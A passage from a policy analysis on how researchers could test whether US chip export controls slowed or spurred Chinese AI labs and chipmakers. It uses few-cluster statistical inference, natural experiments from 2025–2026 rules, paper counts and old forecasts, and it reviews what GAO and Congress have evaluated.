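Adding more American or European labs to the comparison helps only up to a point. Alvarez and Ferman (2023) note in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* that when few units receive the treatment, difference-in-differences estimates don't converge on the true value as the sample grows. One exceptional hire or failed training run at a Chinese lab can still distort the result, no matter how many other labs are included.

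*Inference with few treated units* (2025) reports that one kind of test needs a minimum number of treated units, which here are labs. Researchers reverse the sign of each lab's estimated effect in every possible combination and see how unusual the real result is. Five labs allow 2⁵, or 32, combinations, so in a two-sided test even the most extreme result has a 2/32, or 6%, probability of arising by chance. That is too high for the usual 5% standard. With six labs the probability falls to 3%. China has enough leading labs for this test, but not many more than the six it requires.

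The problem is worse if something else affected all Chinese labs at once, such as a national subsidy. China then counts as one case, however many labs it has. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) develops a test for this situation, in which researchers pretend that other groups received the treatment and compare the results. With China and nine other countries, China would rank first by chance one time in ten. Researchers would need 19 other countries to reach the 5% standard, and few countries have any labs near the frontier. The simplest version of this test also assumes that Washington chose China at random, which it didn't. But *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) describes such tests as a useful benchmark, because a result that looks unremarkable even under that assumption is not strong evidence of an effect.

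A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose researchers have good data on six Chinese labs and twelve others, and that no shock affects all the Chinese labs together. Suppose also that yearly efficiency growth varies between labs with a standard deviation of 0.4 in logs, so a fairly lucky lab improves 1.5 times as much as the average one. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

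0.4 × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 0.2.

For researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.56. The controls would have to multiply yearly efficiency growth by e^0.56, or 1.75. If efficiency would otherwise have grown threefold a year, for example, it would have to grow more than fivefold.

With three years of data, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect falls to about 1.4-fold a year, if luck doesn't carry over from one year to the next. But an effect of only 1.17-fold a year would make up for compute that costs 60% more after three years. To detect that effect, researchers would need about 34 labs in each group. A study of six Chinese labs could therefore find no significant effect even if the controls had already backfired.

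### Policy changes as natural experiments

The 2025 halt in H20 sales was too short to reveal much about research, but chip orders respond faster. Monthly figures for Chinese chip sales and for the price of rented compute would show whether buyers turned to Huawei in April and back to Nvidia in the summer. If output didn't rise with orders, a shortage of memory chips or factory capacity was probably holding Chinese chipmakers back.

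The January 2026 decision to allow H200 exports to China would have been a better experiment if Beijing had let more of the chips in. Researchers could still check whether ByteDance and Tencent, which received some, then did less work on Huawei's software than companies that received none. But that comparison would be weak evidence, because both are among China's richest technology companies and the shipments were small.

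Under the November 2026 rule, labs that rented large numbers of chips abroad could lose much of their compute, while labs that mostly used chips in China will lose little. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide case by case, so similar labs may fare differently for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, such as who owns the data centre. Data centres that supply Chinese companies with less compute than the rule's threshold need no licence under this part of the rule, which provides another comparison.

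The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. A company like ByteDance could therefore keep using foreign chips for its recommendations but not for its language models. If only the language-model teams became much more efficient, a company-wide change in management or budget could not explain it. This comparison would fail if companies secretly used the exempt chips to train language models.

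Critics should expect the labs that lose the most compute to improve their efficiency faster than other Chinese labs and keep releasing models on schedule. Defenders should expect longer gaps between releases, which Moonshot has forecast for its major models and researchers can check. Useful results could start appearing in late 2027, unless Washington changes the rules again first. The rule also made it harder for some designers to have chips made abroad, so researchers can't attribute every later change in Chinese chip production to the limits on renting.

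### Efficiency papers and old forecasts

Anyone could run the test on research papers now, because the data are public. Jin and colleagues have published the search terms they used to find efficiency papers, but they compared raw counts of papers. A better measure is the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency, with each paper counted once. If that share rose more in China than in the United States and in third countries, Chinese researchers probably shifted toward efficiency.

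The H800's slow links gave labs a reason to study training methods that need less communication between chips, but no reason to study models for phones. If papers on both topics increased equally, something other than the controls was probably responsible. Company papers are more informative than university papers, since universities seldom train frontier models. The leading American labs keep many of their methods secret, so third countries are the better comparison. Even a clear result would show only that researchers changed topics, not that they found better methods than they otherwise would have.

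Forecasts made before October 2022 are a useful counterfactual for the chip industry because the forecasters couldn't have known the details of the export controls introduced that month. Researchers could compare old forecasts of factory capacity, production technology and Chinese toolmakers' market share with what happened. The AI boom also surprised most forecasters, so researchers would need to make the same comparison for Taiwan and South Korea. If China produced 20% more than forecast while the other two produced 50% more, China's output relative to forecast would be a fifth lower than theirs (1.2/1.5 = 0.8).

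Forecasts for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly didn't cover, would help separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese subsidies. China's self-sufficiency target for 2025 can't replace a forecast, because governments often set targets they don't expect to reach.

### What each side should predict

| Test | Data needed | Critics' prediction | Defenders' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
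| Efficiency before and after the rules | Training compute and private test scores | Chinese labs speed up relative to both American labs and compute-poor labs elsewhere | No relative speed-up |
| Access to chips abroad | Each lab's rented compute, budget and staff | Labs with poor access gain efficiency faster | Labs with good access do as well or better |
| H20 stop and restart, 2025 | Monthly chip orders and output | Chinese chip output rises with orders | Orders rise but output doesn't |
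| H200 opening, 2026 | Deliveries to each company, work on Huawei software | Companies that get H200s do less for Huawei | They do as much as before |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licence decisions, efficiency, release dates | Labs that lose compute gain efficiency and keep their release schedule | Their releases slow down |
| Efficiency papers | Share of each country's AI papers | China's share rises more than others' | Shares rise together |
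| Chip output | Forecasts from before October 2022 | China beats its forecasts by more than other chipmaking countries | China does worse than they do, at least in advanced chips |

The critics in this table argue that controls help both Chinese labs and Chinese chipmakers, but they could be right about chipmakers and wrong about labs.

### Results that should change minds

An effect on efficiency would matter most if it were larger than the loss of compute. If the November rule ended all renting and so cut Chinese companies' compute at the end of 2027 by about a third, then to make up for the loss their methods would have to become about 1.5 times as efficient as they would have been without the rule. If the labs that lost the most compute achieved that gain by 2028, without more distillation or new sources of chips, defenders should accept that this control had failed to slow them. Critics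 should accept that scarcity had mainly hurt those labs if the labs became no more efficient than others and released fewer models.

In the first year, a comparison of so few labs could easily miss a 1.5-fold gain. Several tests that have different weaknesses but point the same way therefore deserve more weight than any one of them. Technical reports can also help. If engineers document a method that saves a lot of compute and explain that they developed it because they had lost access to foreign chips, that is good evidence that the loss led to the method, even if it comes from a single lab.

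The two sides can check Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei, without foreign memory, could produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. If Huawei reached 10% with Chinese memory, China would be overcoming the equipment controls much faster than expected. To judge whether the controls had caused that progress or merely failed to prevent it, the two sides would still need to compare it with forecasts from before 2022.

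### What governments have evaluated, and what they could publish

American senators asked GAO to study how effective the October 2022 rule had been, including its effect on American companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. GAO's December 2024 report described how officials had written the rules and how companies were complying with them, but it stated, "We did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives." Another GAO report, *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025), covered the bureau's staffing and information sharing.

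Congress has considered asking for more evidence. In January 2026 a House committee voted 47–0 for a bill to commission a report on China's AI capabilities, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In April two members introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, which would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to assess every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Officials would have to state each control's original purpose and its effects on China's military, chip industry and AI capabilities. They would also have to find out whether sales lost by American companies went to allied or Chinese ones. The department would publish the report, with a classified annex if necessary.

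The same committee passed the bill unanimously. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill asks for quantitative evidence but doesn't require officials to estimate what would have happened without each control. Its sponsor, Rep. Greg Stanton, said in remarks his office published in *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* that Beijing's drive for self-reliance had accelerated since 2022. The missing estimate matters because that acceleration is compatible with either side's account. The agency that writes the controls would also take part in the evaluation, and companies that lose sales because of them would be consulted, so independent researchers should be able to check the results.

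Settling the dispute would require data that only the government has. Licence applications could show which chips exporters want to send, how many and to whom. The November rule should add much more, because data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies now have to apply for licences. Companies that use an exemption to send advanced chips to American firms in Malaysia and four other countries also have to meet reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security could publish quarterly totals by type of chip and country, and let approved researchers study the confidential records of individual companies. Delaying publication by a year would protect most commercial secrets and make it harder for smugglers to learn where enforcement is weak.

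Public counts of chips are too incomplete to measure China's computing capacity reliably. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified about 500 large systems built since 2019 from company announcements and other public sources. Its data include only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. The paper also discusses signs that Chinese owners have become more secretive. If owners hide more of their systems when export controls tighten, China's capacity will seem to fall even when it doesn't. Regular government estimates, with ranges and an explanation of the method, would give researchers a way to check the public counts.

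The bureau could also attach a dated forecast to each new rule. It announced the remote-access rule without quantifying the computing involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). A useful forecast might read, "At the end of 2027, Chinese companies will have 5 to 7 million H100-equivalents. Without this rule, they would have had 7 to 10 million." Nobody can check the second number directly, but publishing it in advance would prevent officials from later choosing one that fits the result. Critics could publish their own forecasts in the same form.

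The US government could learn more by introducing a rule in different countries on different dates, which would give researchers new comparison groups. But Chinese companies would have time to move their work to countries where the rule didn't yet apply.

### What the data cannot decide

Better data could narrow the disagreement over how much compute the controls remove, whether scarce chips lead labs to find better methods, and how fast Chinese chipmakers improve. But data could not determine which of the government's aims should come first, or how much harm to American companies or allies is acceptable in return for a longer lead, so people who agree on the data could still disagree about whether the policy had worked.

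The choice of time horizon is partly a question of fact, because it depends on when AI becomes decisive, if it ever does. But people have to act on a forecast of that date, and much of the evidence about the controls' effects will arrive late. The effects of the November rule on new models may become visible in 2027 or 2028, while those of the equipment controls may not be clear until the 2030s. Anyone who expects AI to be decisive by 2028 can't wait for proof about China's chip industry, and by their reasoning the answer would matter little by then. Those who expect a slower transition have more reason to wait, and more to lose if the controls turn out to have built up a lasting competitor.
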